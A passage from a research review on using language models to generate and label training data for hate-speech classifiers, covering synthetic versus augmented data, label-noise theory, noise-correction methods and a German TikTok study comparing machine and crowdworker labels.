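2. on the same messages with labels from Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), GPT-4o or Grok-2
3. on conversations and labels that came entirely from one of these models (a small part of the Llama text came from the older Llama 3)

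Each result is an average over at least 45 training runs, tested on 439 real messages labelled by experts. The wholly synthetic training sets in the table are twice the size of the real one.

| Training data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real messages, expert labels | 81.5 | 77.0 |
| Real messages, Llama 3.3 labels | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Real messages, GPT-4o labels | 77.9 | 70.2 |
| Real messages, Grok-2 labels | 75.2 | 72.1 |
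| Llama messages | 75.8 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o messages | 70.4 | 45.2 |
| Grok-2 messages | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| None (always "harmless") | 69.7 | 41.1 |

The last row follows from the share of harmless messages in the test set.

For all three models, labelling real messages worked better than inventing new ones. With Llama's labels, BERT lost 2.4 points of accuracy, or about ten test messages. With Llama's own messages, it lost 5.7 points of accuracy and ten points of macro-F1. Kazemi and colleagues call the accuracy close to that of human data, but macro-F1 gives a better idea of the loss, because always answering "harmless" already scores 69.7% accuracy. A fifth of the expert-labelled data, about 260 training messages, gave a macro-F1 of 67.7, slightly more than about 2,600 messages written by Llama.

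The classifier trained on GPT-4o's messages seems to have labeled nearly everything harmless. Yet GPT-4o was the best of the three at labeling real messages, with an accuracy of 83.1% on the test set, better than any version of BERT. A team therefore can't use a model's labeling accuracy to decide whether it should write the training posts.

BERT often scored above 90% on synthetic messages held back from training, but below 83% on real ones. Kazemi and colleagues suspect that the synthetic messages were less varied, or that the harm in them was more obvious.

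The set-up probably made the synthetic data look better than it otherwise would have, because the models received the same four scenarios that the students had acted out, such as a shy boy inviting his class to his ballet show. A team that knew less about the messages it would face might do worse. On the other hand, the real messages were also role play, and all three models are now old.

### Do generated posts beat simple copies?

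Generation also has much cheaper alternatives. A team can repeat its gold posts (oversampling) or make small random edits to them. Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), a standard set of such edits, replaces words with synonyms or inserts, swaps or deletes words. A swap might turn the Ruritanian post into "Typical again, late Ruritanians and not even sorry".

Casula and Tonelli (2023), in *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*, started with 500 or 2,000 gold posts from each of four datasets and added 2,000 written by a tuned GPT-2. They found that the benefits were unreliable and that oversampling sometimes worked just as well. With 500 posts from a dataset full of disputed tweets, generated posts raised both reported scores by three to six points, while oversampling raised one score more and the other less. On an easier dataset, generated posts raised scores by at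 most one point.

A later study, *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (Casula and Tonelli, 2025), used newer generators and looked at each target of hate separately. It added about 30,000 synthetic posts to 1,000 gold ones. The table shows the DeBERTa classifier's F1 on hateful posts. For the last column, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) generated the synthetic posts from a prompt with three examples and the name of the target group.

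| Target | Gold only | Oversampling | EDA | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.589 |
| Origin | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.582 | 0.578 |
| Age | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.620 |
| Gender | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.687 | 0.678 |
| Race | 0.696 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Disability | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.799 | 0.774 |
| Sexuality | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.806 | 0.801 |
| All posts | 0.652 | 0.653 | 0.714 | 0.701 |

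EDA beat every generator for every target except age. Most of its leads over Llama are too small to mean much, but it needs almost no computing. The oversampling column may contain an error, since every group improves while the overall score doesn't. On HateCheck's artificial posts, the difference was large. EDA's F1 ranged from 0.40 to 0.64 across groups, while no generator got above 0.46 for any group.

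Two annotators also read 1,120 of the generated texts. All 70 they checked from one version of T5, an older Google model, were nonsense. Yet the classifier trained on that version's output had an F1 of 0.700 on hateful posts, almost the same as the one trained on Llama's output, 86% of which was realistic. So a higher score after adding synthetic posts is weak evidence that the classifier learned anything about hate from them. Casula and Tonelli suggest that EDA works because small disturbances make a classifier more robust, and nonsense may have a similar effect.

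In an earlier version of the work, *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula and Tonelli (2024) found that a mixture of simple edits and generated posts tended to work best.

### What rewriting keeps and loses

Rewriting starts from a real post, so the result should stay closer to what people say. In *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024) had Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) reword two English datasets, then trained RoBERTa on the rewrites alone. On tweets about three political topics, RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.779 when trained on either the originals or paraphrases, and 0.783 when trained on more informal versions. Results on the other dataset were just as close.

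The model produced at least nine paraphrases of each of the 2,161 tweets, but only 1,444 tweets had one that passed the filters. Between 95% and 98% of the discarded paraphrases failed because a classifier labeled them differently from the original tweet. Some had presumably lost the abuse, and the classifier may have misjudged others.

The wording changed too. In the original tweets, four of the five words most typical of abuse were vulgar. In the paraphrases, the top five included "person", "individual" and "expressing", which suggests that Llama 2 sometimes described an insult politely instead of repeating it. But a standard measure of lexical diversity rose from about 52 to between 60 and 70, so the narrower vocabulary that Kazemi and colleagues suspected isn't inevitable.

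Losing swear words in the rewrites can even help a classifier. Training on rewrites of the second dataset instead of the originals raised F1 on abuse in the political tweets from 0.26 to as much as 0.42. Casula and colleagues think rewriting removed cues specific to one dataset. But training on informal rewrites of the political tweets lowered F1 on HateCheck from 0.57 to 0.49.

Refusals also distort the data. Models with safety training avoid writing abuse, which is partly why Casula and colleagues chose rewriting. In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, the models sometimes refused, and the team repeated its requests until it had enough text. Kath and colleagues describe research in which models tended not to produce certain categories of harm and skewed the sentiment of the rest. A team can end up with many mild insults and few threats, and the total count won't show the gap.

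Generated posts can also be about the wrong identity group. When Casula and Tonelli (2025) asked models for posts about a particular group, only 36% to 72% of the usable texts were about that group, depending on the model and method. One text requested as hate about age attacked people for their race. A team that requests equal numbers of posts for every group therefore has to count how many it received for each.

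Machine-written posts also lack context. They have no real speaker, which matters when judging whether a slur is reclaimed, and no thread above them unless the model writes one. They can't refer to events after the model's training.

### When generation is worth trying

The case for generating posts is strongest for kinds of hate that real collections barely contain. Age was one of the rarest targets in the 2025 study, and it was the only one for which Llama beat simple edits, though scores for age varied a lot between runs. However, Kath and colleagues cite a study in which each additional batch of GPT-4's posts improved the classifier less than the one before.

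Privacy is a second reason. An annotator working with Casula and colleagues searched online for tweets from their dataset and found about 60% of those still public. When the annotator searched using the rewrites instead, none of the originals turned up. Rewrites are therefore easier to share, and they remain available after users or platforms delete the real posts. They don't guarantee anonymity, because a rewrite can keep a personal detail or the model can add one from its training data. *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research* (a 2024 review) also warns that nobody yet fully understands the wider effects of training models increasingly on synthetic data.

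Generation can also save annotators a lot of reading. If 65% of the generated "hate" texts are actually hateful, as in the GPT-2 corpus, a team could get 1,000 checked examples of hate speech by reading about 1,540 texts instead of half a million random tweets. But almost two thirds of what the annotators read would be hateful.

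## How do labelling errors reach the trained classifier?

Very few ordinary posts are hateful, the opposite of the mix in a generated set. This makes the "hateful" class of a silver set much less reliable than the labeller's overall accuracy suggests. Suppose a language model labels 10,000 posts, of which 300 are hateful. It correctly labels 90% of the hateful posts and 95% of the harmless ones.

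| | Labelled "hateful" | Labelled "not hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hateful posts | 270 | 30 |
| 9,700 harmless posts | 485 | 9,215 |

Almost 95% of the labels are correct, but 485 of the 755 "hateful" labels (64%) are wrong, compared with 30 of the 9,245 "not hateful" labels (0.3%). On a test set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, about 5% of the same model's "hateful" labels would be wrong. A good score on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a silver set drawn from ordinary posts.

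A student classifier trained on these labels may be wrong about hate much less than 64% of the time, depending on which posts are mislabelled.

### When the errors are random

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out what happens when labels flip at random. Let *a* be the rate at which the labeller misses hateful posts and *b* the rate at which it flags harmless ones. Both rates are constant, so every hateful post has the same chance of being missed, whatever its wording. If a post with a given text has a probability *p* of being hateful, the probability that its silver label is "hateful" is

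(1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* + *b*.

In the example, *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.05, so this silver probability is 0.85*p* + 0.05. It is 0.05 for a post that is certainly harmless, 0.475 for one that is equally likely to be harmless or hateful, and 0.90 for one that is certainly hateful. The silver probability always rises with *p*, so a student that learns it perfectly will still rank the posts in the right order. Only the best threshold changes, from 0.5 to (1 − *a* + *b*)/2, which is 0.475 here.

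A "hateful" class with 64% wrong labels can still train a good classifier because the 485 false alarms are spread evenly over 9,700 harmless posts. Any common kind of harmless post, such as complaints about late trains, has about 19 "not hateful" labels for every "hateful" one, so the student learns that such posts are harmless.

The order stays the same only if *a* + *b* is below 1. If the sum is exactly 1, every post has the same silver probability and the labels contain no information. If it is above 1, the order reverses.

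The threshold matters more when the labeller misses many hateful posts. In the Arabic meme study, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 54% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged about 6.5% of the harmless ones. If those errors were random, no meme would have more than a 0.46 probability of a hateful silver label, and the best threshold would be about 0.26. A student model that kept the usual threshold of 0.5 would label every meme harmless, even if it ranked them perfectly, so its F1 on hate would be 0. Its ROC AUC would be unaffected. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on telescope data, also makes the point that finding the threshold is the only difficulty under these assumptions. A team that gets a useless F1 from silver data should therefore try other thresholds on some gold posts before discarding the labels.

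The theory also assumes plenty of data. Natarajan and colleagues flipped labels in several small datasets, including one of 270 heart patients. With 20% of the labels flipped, one of their methods still classified 83% of the patients correctly. With 40% flipped, it was right for 57%, barely better than the 56% from always guessing the larger class.

A large network can also memorise individual wrong labels. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on news articles with randomly flipped labels. Its accuracy on correctly labelled articles rose at first, while it was learning general patterns, and then fell sharply as it memorised the errors. Stopping training at the peak prevented most of the damage, and a validation set with equally noisy labels was often enough to find that peak. With 70% of the labels replaced at random, BERT's accuracy fell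 by only about 10%. There were four classes, so the correct label was still the most common one for each kind of article.

### When the errors depend on the text

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes systematic error from random error, which varies unpredictably from text to text, as when a model labels the same ambiguous post differently on each run. A classifier trained on these labels can learn systematic errors as if they were part of the definition of hate.

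Suppose that 500 of the 9,700 harmless posts mention Ruritanians, and the teacher flags 450 of them (90%) because of the name. It flags only 35 of the other 9,200 harmless posts, and still catches 90% of the hateful ones. The totals are the same as before, with 485 false alarms and 64% of the "hateful" labels wrong, but the effect on the student is very different.

For posts about Ruritanians, *a* is 0.10 and *b* is now 0.90. These add up to 1, so every such post has a silver probability of 0.90, whether it is an insult or a train timetable. A post about another group has a silver probability of only about 0.81, even if it is hateful with a probability of 0.9. A student that learns these labels perfectly will rank the timetable above the likely hate, so any threshold that flags the likely hate will also flag the timetable.

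More silver data doesn't fix this problem. With 100,000 posts instead of 10,000, the student would see about 4,500 harmless Ruritanian posts labelled "hateful" and 500 labelled correctly. The proportion is the same, and the student has ten times as much evidence for it. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* splits a student's expected error into the gap between the true labels and the teacher's, and the error from learning the teacher's labels from a limited sample. The split is approximate, but more silver posts still shrink only the second part. This would explain why students trained on language models' labels tend to stop improving early.

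Errors that depend on the text don't always spoil the ranking. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) let *a* and *b* vary from post to post. They proved that the ranking is preserved if, roughly, errors become rarer as posts become easier to judge. Human mistakes plausibly follow this pattern, but a teacher that flags a timetable because of one word breaks it by mislabelling an easy post.

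Menon and colleagues also looked at the case where each post has its own error rate *f*, which is below one half and the same in both directions. The best decisions at a threshold of 0.5 then stay the same, but this doesn't hold for F1, because the best threshold for F1 is often not 0.5. If a platform wants to flag every post with at least a 20% chance of being hateful, the right cut-off on the silver probability is 0.2 + 0.6*f*. The cut-off is 0.26 for posts with an error rate of 10% and 0.38 for those with 30%, so no single cut-off is right for both.

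Zhu and colleagues tested text-dependent errors on news in Hausa, a language spoken in West Africa. The labels came from word lists, so an article naming an African country or capital, for example, was labelled "Africa". About half of the labels were wrong, and BERT's accuracy was as much as 35% lower than with correct labels. BERT had lost far less accuracy from random flips in English articles, even with more labels wrong. Some of the difference may come from the size of the datasets, since there were about 2,000 Hausa articles and 108,000 English ones. But the two kinds of error also affected training differently. After random flips, BERT's loss (the penalty for disagreeing with a label) was usually much higher on wrong labels than on correct ones. With the word lists, the losses on wrong and correct labels overlapped much more, which suggests that BERT was learning the lists' mistakes.

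### Which kind do language models make?

Language models' errors seem to be mostly of the second kind. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of wrong label on SemEval, a task with nine classes in which a classifier names the relationship between two things in a sentence. About half of the labels were wrong in each case:

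| Source of the wrong labels | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random replacement by any other class | 65% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 52% |
| Replacement by one particular similar class | 41% |

BERT performed worse when trained on Llama 3's labels than on labels with a similar rate of random errors. Llama 3 tended to confuse classes with related meanings, and two other language models made similar errors.

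Studies closer to hate speech also find consistent errors. Kath and colleagues describe research in which models overreacted to sensitive terms when labelling abuse, much like the teacher in the Ruritanian example. They add that flawed explanations can pass such biases on to the detectors trained with them. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three open 7-billion-parameter models and found that, in the worst cases, their estimates of how common a class was were off by 20 to 40 percentage points. On tweets about abortion, all three leaned towards "neutral" under every prompt. That result rests on 280 tweets, and today's best models are far stronger, but systematic error would produce this kind of consistency across prompts.

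Training a different student model on the same labels may not help. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a study of Bengali social media, language models tended to assign ambiguous posts to the most common class. Students trained on their labels did well where that class was common and failed on classes that people had identified. The pattern was nearly identical across students, from small encoders to large language models.

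### How self-training feeds mistakes back

In self-training, a classifier's mistakes become part of the next training set. Suppose it gives each of 100 posts about Ruritanians an 86% chance of being hateful, and this estimate is exactly right, so 14 of the posts are harmless. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, all 100 enter the training set labelled "hateful", with no record of the 14% chance of error. The next classifier gives such posts higher scores, and probably also raises the scores of similar posts that had just missed the threshold. Those that now reach it join the training set in the following round.

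Gold posts can slow or reverse this if they contradict the mistake, so it is worth keeping them in the training data, as Leite and colleagues did. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) goes further and uses a set of clean labels to help correct the others in each round. But a few hundred gold posts may include no harmless mention of Ruritanians.

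*Self-Train, Then Buy* trained BERT on one hate-speech dataset and adapted it to another in up to six rounds, using only BERT's own labels with a confidence of at least 0.85. Across six pairings of datasets, average ROC AUC fell from 0.672 to 0.647. The score fell in three pairings, rose in one and did not change in the other two, where no post reached the threshold. Each round restarted from the BERT trained on gold data but added no gold posts from either dataset, so the new training set had no gold labels to correct BERT's confident mistakes.

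The threshold can make the silver set worse. Suppose the teacher labels the 450 harmless Ruritanian posts hateful with high confidence, because the name alone decides the label. Its confidence is lower for the other 35 false alarms and for about 100 of the 270 hateful posts it caught, in which the hate is only implied. A confidence filter removes those 135 posts, leaving the "hateful" class with 170 correct labels and 450 wrong ones. The share of wrong labels rises from 64% to 73%. The student also loses most of its examples of implicit hate, which it needed most.

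Real teacher models are probably not this bad, but in the same study LLaMA 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, got 7% to 35% of its confident labels wrong, depending on the dataset.

### Correcting the loss

Researchers have proposed many ways to train on wrong labels. One starts from an error matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each label. The matrix for the first example is:

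| | Labelled "hateful" | Labelled "not hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hateful | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Truly harmless | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Natarajan and colleagues use these rates to change the training loss. Let *H* be the student's loss if the post is hateful and *N* its loss if the post is harmless. The corrected loss for a post with the silver label "hateful" is

(0.95*H* − 0.10*N*) / 0.85,

and for a post labelled "not hateful" it is

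(0.90*N* − 0.05*H*) / 0.85.

A truly hateful post gets the first loss 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The *N* terms cancel, so the average loss is exactly *H*, as it would be if the label were always right. For harmless posts, the *H* terms cancel and the average loss is *N*.

This correction works if the error rates are known and constant within each class. The 0.85 in both formulas is 1 − *a* − *b*, which is 0 for the posts about Ruritanians. The correction would divide by zero for these posts because their silver labels carry no information about the true labels.

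Finding the rates is also hard, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this the bottleneck for using such methods in practice. A team could compare silver and gold labels on a random sample, but 300 posts with 3% hate would include only about nine hateful ones, so each additional miss would raise the estimate of *a* by 11 percentage points. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) estimates the rates from the noisy labels alone. Under the formula above, the silver probability always lies between *b* and 1 − *a*. If some posts are certainly harmless and others certainly hateful, a good classifier's lowest prediction gives *b* and its highest gives 1 − *a*. With the Ruritanian teacher, the lowest prediction would be about 0.004, so the estimated false-alarm rate would be close to zero.

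Even knowing the matrix exactly may not help much. Zhu and colleagues gave BERT the true matrix, and also tried label smoothing and co-teaching, both described below. The best method beat plain BERT by less than 4% when the label errors were random and by less than 1.5% when they came from word lists.

### Softening the labels

Label smoothing makes every training target slightly less certain. With two classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, "hateful" becomes 0.95 instead of 1, and "not hateful" becomes 0.05 instead of 0. The student is then less likely to become extremely confident or to memorise a label that contradicts similar posts. Smoothing adjusts every label by the same amount, so it can't change which class a systematic error favours. A harmless Ruritanian post labelled "hateful" would still have a target of 0.95.

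Unlike smoothed labels, the teacher's soft labels vary with the post. They help if the teacher's confidence is lower when it is wrong, which is only partly true of language models. A teacher that gives every Ruritanian post a 98% probability of being hateful would pass that error to the classifier almost unchanged.

Two recent studies suggest that soft labels do more than smooth the targets, though both concern text generation, not classification. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a teacher's probabilities helped most on words that were hard to predict, whereas smoothing should in theory help most on easy ones. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that a mixture of hard and soft labels works better than either alone. For hate speech, such a mixture is easy to try if the teacher's probabilities are available.

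### Removing suspect labels

Other methods flag individual labels that are probably wrong, so that a team can delete them or have a person check them. The simplest is the small-loss filter, which drops the posts with the highest loss in each round, on the assumption that correct labels are easier for the student to learn.

Dropping the posts with the highest loss is risky when hate is rare. In the example, 755 of the 10,000 posts are labelled "hateful", and a student trained mostly on harmless posts will tend to have a high loss on all 755 at first. Dropping the top 10% by loss, or 1,000 posts, could remove the entire class.

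Confident learning, a method developed by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, adjusts for differences between the classes:

1. Split the silver posts into several parts. Train a classifier on all but one part and have it predict the labels of the part left out, until every post has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the posts that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
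3. If a post's predicted probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold, count its label as a probable error.
4. Use these counts to estimate the error matrix, and delete or review the most suspicious labels.

For example, posts labelled "not hateful" might have an average predicted probability of 0.97 for that class. A post labelled "hateful" would then count as a probable error if the classifier gave it a 0.98 probability of being "not hateful". Each class has its own threshold, so generally low scores for a rare class don't make the whole class look mislabelled.

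The method assumes that labelling errors depend on a post's class and not on its text. A classifier trained on the Ruritanian labels would learn to associate the name with hate speech, so its predictions would match the 450 false alarms and contradict the teacher's correct labels on 50 harmless Ruritanian posts. The method could therefore recommend deleting those 50 correct labels.

Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?*, compared several such methods on a different task, distinguishing complex sentences from simple ones. They labelled every sentence from Wikipedia "complex" and every sentence from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, "simple", which made many of the labels wrong. The table shows ROC AUC on test sentences they cleaned by hand.

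| Method | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Grouping similar sentences to find outliers | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Small-loss filter | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Co-teaching | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Error matrix | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Label smoothing | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The large English gains may have arisen because the first English model failed to train properly. One version of the grouping method reached 0.92 after deleting only 0.84% of the sentences, and so few wrong labels seem unlikely to have reduced BERT to guessing. In French, where plain BERT already worked, the best method added two points and two others made the results much worse. The methods' estimates of the share of bad English labels ranged from under 1% to 43%.

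### Comparing models

Co-teaching trains two students. In each round, each student picks the posts on which its own loss is lowest, and the other trains on those posts. As in co-training, the hope is that the two make different mistakes. But both learn from the same silver labels, so both will have low loss on systematically mislabelled posts. The method also needs an estimate of how many labels to drop. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an astronomy paper, points out that standard co-teaching does not account for errors concentrated in one class, as they are in the "hateful" class here.

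A team can also compare labels from different language models, or from one model given different prompts, and treat disagreement as a warning. This catches only the mistakes that the models or prompts don't share. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that generative models agreed more with each other than with human labels on all but the easiest replies to YouTube videos. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found a bias against African American English in all 19 models it tested.

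Agreement between models still has some value for selecting labels. *Self-Train, Then Buy* reports an average ROC AUC of 0.778 when it kept only the BERT labels on which BERT and LLaMA 3 differed least, compared with 0.647 when it selected labels by BERT's own confidence. The paper warns that this kind of filter may keep the easier posts and hide the difficult ones, where human judgment is most useful.

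*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* tested two ways of choosing which LLM labels to replace with gold labels. Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters, from 2024) labelled tweets as hateful, offensive or neither. The first method replaced the labels about which Qwen was least certain, and the second replaced those that changed when the prompt contained different examples. RoBERTa's macro-F1 was 61.4 with the first method and 74.1 with the second, close to the 75.2 it reached with gold labels alone. The comparison may be unfair, because the paper doesn't report how many labels the second method replaced, and using more gold labels should raise the score. The second method also requires running the language model several times on every post.

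### Do the remedies work on language models' errors?

Most tests of these methods use artificial errors, and the results can be very good. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) trained RoBERTa to sort questions by type, using a standard dataset called TREC with 40% of the labels deliberately corrupted. Co-teaching raised accuracy from 72.8% to 91.6%.

Ye and colleagues found that co-teaching made no difference when Llama 3 labelled the same dataset. Their table also covers claims about numbers in financial texts (NumClaim), relationships in SemEval, and topics of newsgroup posts (20News). Llama 3 labelled every dataset without examples in the prompt, and the figures are accuracy on gold labels.

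| | NumClaim | TREC | SemEval | 20News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 itself | 89.9 | 81.8 | 47.5 | 74.0 |
| BERT, no remedy | 90.5 | 80.6 | 51.6 | 71.2 |
| BERT, co-teaching | 92.3 | 80.2 | 52.5 | 71.0 |
| BERT, learned error matrix (NPC) | 90.8 | 79.5 | 50.7 | 70.6 |
| BERT, SiDyP | 93.6 | 84.8 | 64.3 | 72.7 |

Ye and colleagues propose SiDyP, a method that uses the labels of similar texts to make a short list of likely true labels for each text, then trains a second model to choose among them. It beat every other method they tried, including on labels from GPT-4o and Mixtral. The largest gain was on SemEval, where about half of the labels were wrong. On NumClaim, the only task with two classes, the gain was three points.

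None of these tasks involves hate speech. SiDyP's main assumption is that similar texts have mostly correct labels, and this could fail for hate speech. The texts most similar to a harmless post about Ruritanians are other posts about Ruritanians, and the teacher has mislabelled those too.

*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) tested two newer labelling models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, on finding names in text. Small models trained on the labels scored within about three points of the prompted labelling model. On one dataset, the prompted model's F1 was 66.2 and the small model's was 65.5, while a small model trained on gold labels reached 82.0. General methods for handling wrong labels changed the average F1 on each dataset by less than one point.

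Results improved when the researchers treated different kinds of error separately. One version ignored some of the words that the language model had left unmarked but the student classified as part of a name. Another did the same for words that the language model had marked. The best version for each dataset gained 0.8 to 2.0 points, but choosing it in advance requires some gold labels to find out which errors are most common. Handling both kinds at once removed too much of the training data and usually lowered the score.

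The same idea might suit hate speech, since the two silver classes have such different error rates. In the 10,000-post example, it makes sense to distrust the "hateful" labels, 64% of which are wrong, and to keep most of the others. None of these studies tested the idea on hateful posts.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also used gold labels to find the wrong silver labels, which they ignored during training. On the dataset where they tried this, the student did almost as well as one trained entirely on gold labels. The remaining silver labels were therefore good enough, and the difficulty was finding the wrong ones without a person to check them.

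## Do machine labels train classifiers as well as human labels do?

A classifier trained on silver labels picks up some of the mistakes of the model that labeled the data. Human annotators also make mistakes, and their labels cost more, so a team with a fixed budget needs to know which labels produce the better classifier.

The most detailed comparison so far is the German TikTok study mentioned earlier, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), by Ahmad Dawar Hakimi, Lea Hirlimann and two colleagues. In its current version, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels beat those trained on crowdworkers' labels by about two points of macro-F1 on average. In an older study by Yucheng Lu and Kazimier Smith, which used much weaker labelling models, classifiers trained on machine labels scored as much as 19 points lower on toxic tweets than those trained on human labels.

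### The TikTok experiment

Hakimi and colleagues collected comments left on the accounts of six German parties between January 2024 and September 2025. After they removed duplicates, emoji-only comments and comments in other languages, 277,902 remained. The task was to find hostility towards immigrants, as opposed to criticism of immigration policy.

Llama 3.3, from 2024, picked out the 25,974 comments about immigration. Two newer models, GPT-5.2 (closed, from OpenAI, December 2025) and Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight, 2026), then labelled all of them.

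Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of the same comments. Three to six of them labelled each of 1,200 comments, and their majority votes became the gold set. Each of the other 3,800 comments got a label from only one worker, and these comments served as the human training set.

The team trained each of four encoder classifiers ten times on each set of labels, using a different random seed each time. They tested the classifiers on 1,020 of the gold comments and used the other 180 to decide when to stop training, so even the classifiers trained on machine labels needed some human labels. The table shows macro-F1.

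| Training labels | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from crowdworkers | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.718 |
| 3,800 from Qwen3.5 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| About 24,700 from Qwen3.5 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 | 0.739 |

Trained on the same 3,800 comments, ModernGBERT scored clearly higher with GPT's labels than with human labels, while the other three encoders scored almost the same with either. With GPT's labels for all 24,774 comments outside the gold set, three encoders scored 2.4 to 4.5 points higher than with human labels, and german-bert scored 2.2 points lower. Qwen's labels matched the human labels only when the larger set was used, with an average lead of 0.4 points.

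The loss on german-bert may come from a single failed run. Over all 40 runs, scores with GPT's labels had a standard deviation of 0.053, compared with 0.018 for Qwen's. A classifier that labeled every comment harmless would score 0.44. If one german-bert run did this and the other nine averaged 0.75, the mean would be 0.72 and the standard deviation over all 40 runs would be close to the reported 0.053.

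The average lead is also small for a test of this size. All the runs use the same 1,020 test comments, about 220 of them hostile, so a two-point lead could shrink or disappear on another sample.

### How good were the human labels?

In the main round, each crowdworker read about 1,100 comments for three hours' pay, or one comment every ten seconds. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.43 on the comments that three of them read.

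The workers also had different thresholds for calling a comment anti-immigrant. One worker applied the label to 37% of the comments in that round, and another to only 16%. The gap depended on the topic. On welfare and economic competition, the strictest worker flagged 65% of comments, and the others flagged between 18% and 33%.

Only one person labeled each training comment, so these differences stayed in the training set, while majority votes evened them out in the gold set. On average, two crowdworkers agreed on 80% of the gold comments, and GPT agreed with the majority on 84.4%. A majority is easier to agree with than a single person, so GPT's labels were probably about as good as another crowdworker's. That would explain the near-tie on 3,800 comments.

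Expert labels might have trained better classifiers than the crowdworkers' labels did. The expert who relabelled 120 gold comments agreed with the crowd majority on 88% of them, but with Qwen on only 76%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen, the model had labelled the comment anti-immigrant and the expert had not. The study shows that a good language model can replace labels from one crowdworker per comment, but it doesn't test whether a model can replace 3,800 expert labels.

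### What the labels cost

Hakimi and colleagues put the cost of the 3,800 human labels at $316. GPT labelled the whole pool for $28, after about $6 of filtering by Llama. Qwen would cost about $73 on rented hardware, or $7 with its reasoning switched off. Switching off the reasoning hardly changed the student classifiers' scores.

The $316 estimate for the training labels is somewhat too high. It comes from dividing the $416 paid in total equally among the 5,000 comments, although each gold comment was read three to six times and each training comment only once. Dividing the total by the 8,150 readings instead gives about $194 for the training labels and $222 for the gold set. This makes GPT's labels seven times cheaper than the human training labels, rather than eleven.

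A team also needs a gold set whichever labels it trains on. With the gold set included and filtering excluded, the total cost is $416 using human labels and about $250 using GPT labels. Nearly all of the $250 is for the gold set.

### Two questions instead of one

Both the crowdworkers and the models answered two questions about each comment:

1. Does it refer to immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or immigration policy?
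2. Does it portray these people negatively, for example through hostility, stereotypes, deportation rhetoric or blame for social problems?

A program labelled the comment anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. The team had first asked people a single overall question, but their answers agreed poorly (kappa = 0.175).

The comment "Wer hat die Grenzen geöffnet?" ("Who opened the borders?") shows why the split helps. It is about immigration and has a hostile tone, so GPT flagged it when asked for a single overall judgement. The second question is whether the comment portrays immigrants negatively, which directs attention to its target, a politician.

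When asked the single question, GPT flagged 30.2% of the pool. When asked two, it flagged 21.8%, close to the 21.7% in the human gold set, and its agreement with the gold labels rose from 77.3% to 84.4%. The improvement was large on welfare and economic competition, where GPT's rate fell from 62% to 34%, compared with 33% for the crowdworkers, and agreement rose from 60% to 75%.

The two-question version helped the students mostly when labels were few. With 3,800 labels, it scored 1.8 to 5.0 points higher on every encoder. With the full set of labels, it scored higher on three encoders, by at most 2.0 points, and lower on german-bert.

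According to the published abstract, machine labels outperform human labels only with the two-question prompt, but the paper's appendix contradicts this. Students trained on the full set of single-question labels scored between 0.739 and 0.751, beating the human labels on three encoders and tying with them on german-bert. The two-question prompt is still worth using because it costs little and removes many false alarms.

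Unlike the other prompt, the single-question prompt defined "anti-immigrant" to include opposition to immigration policies, so GPT was partly following instructions when it flagged attacks on politicians over border policy.

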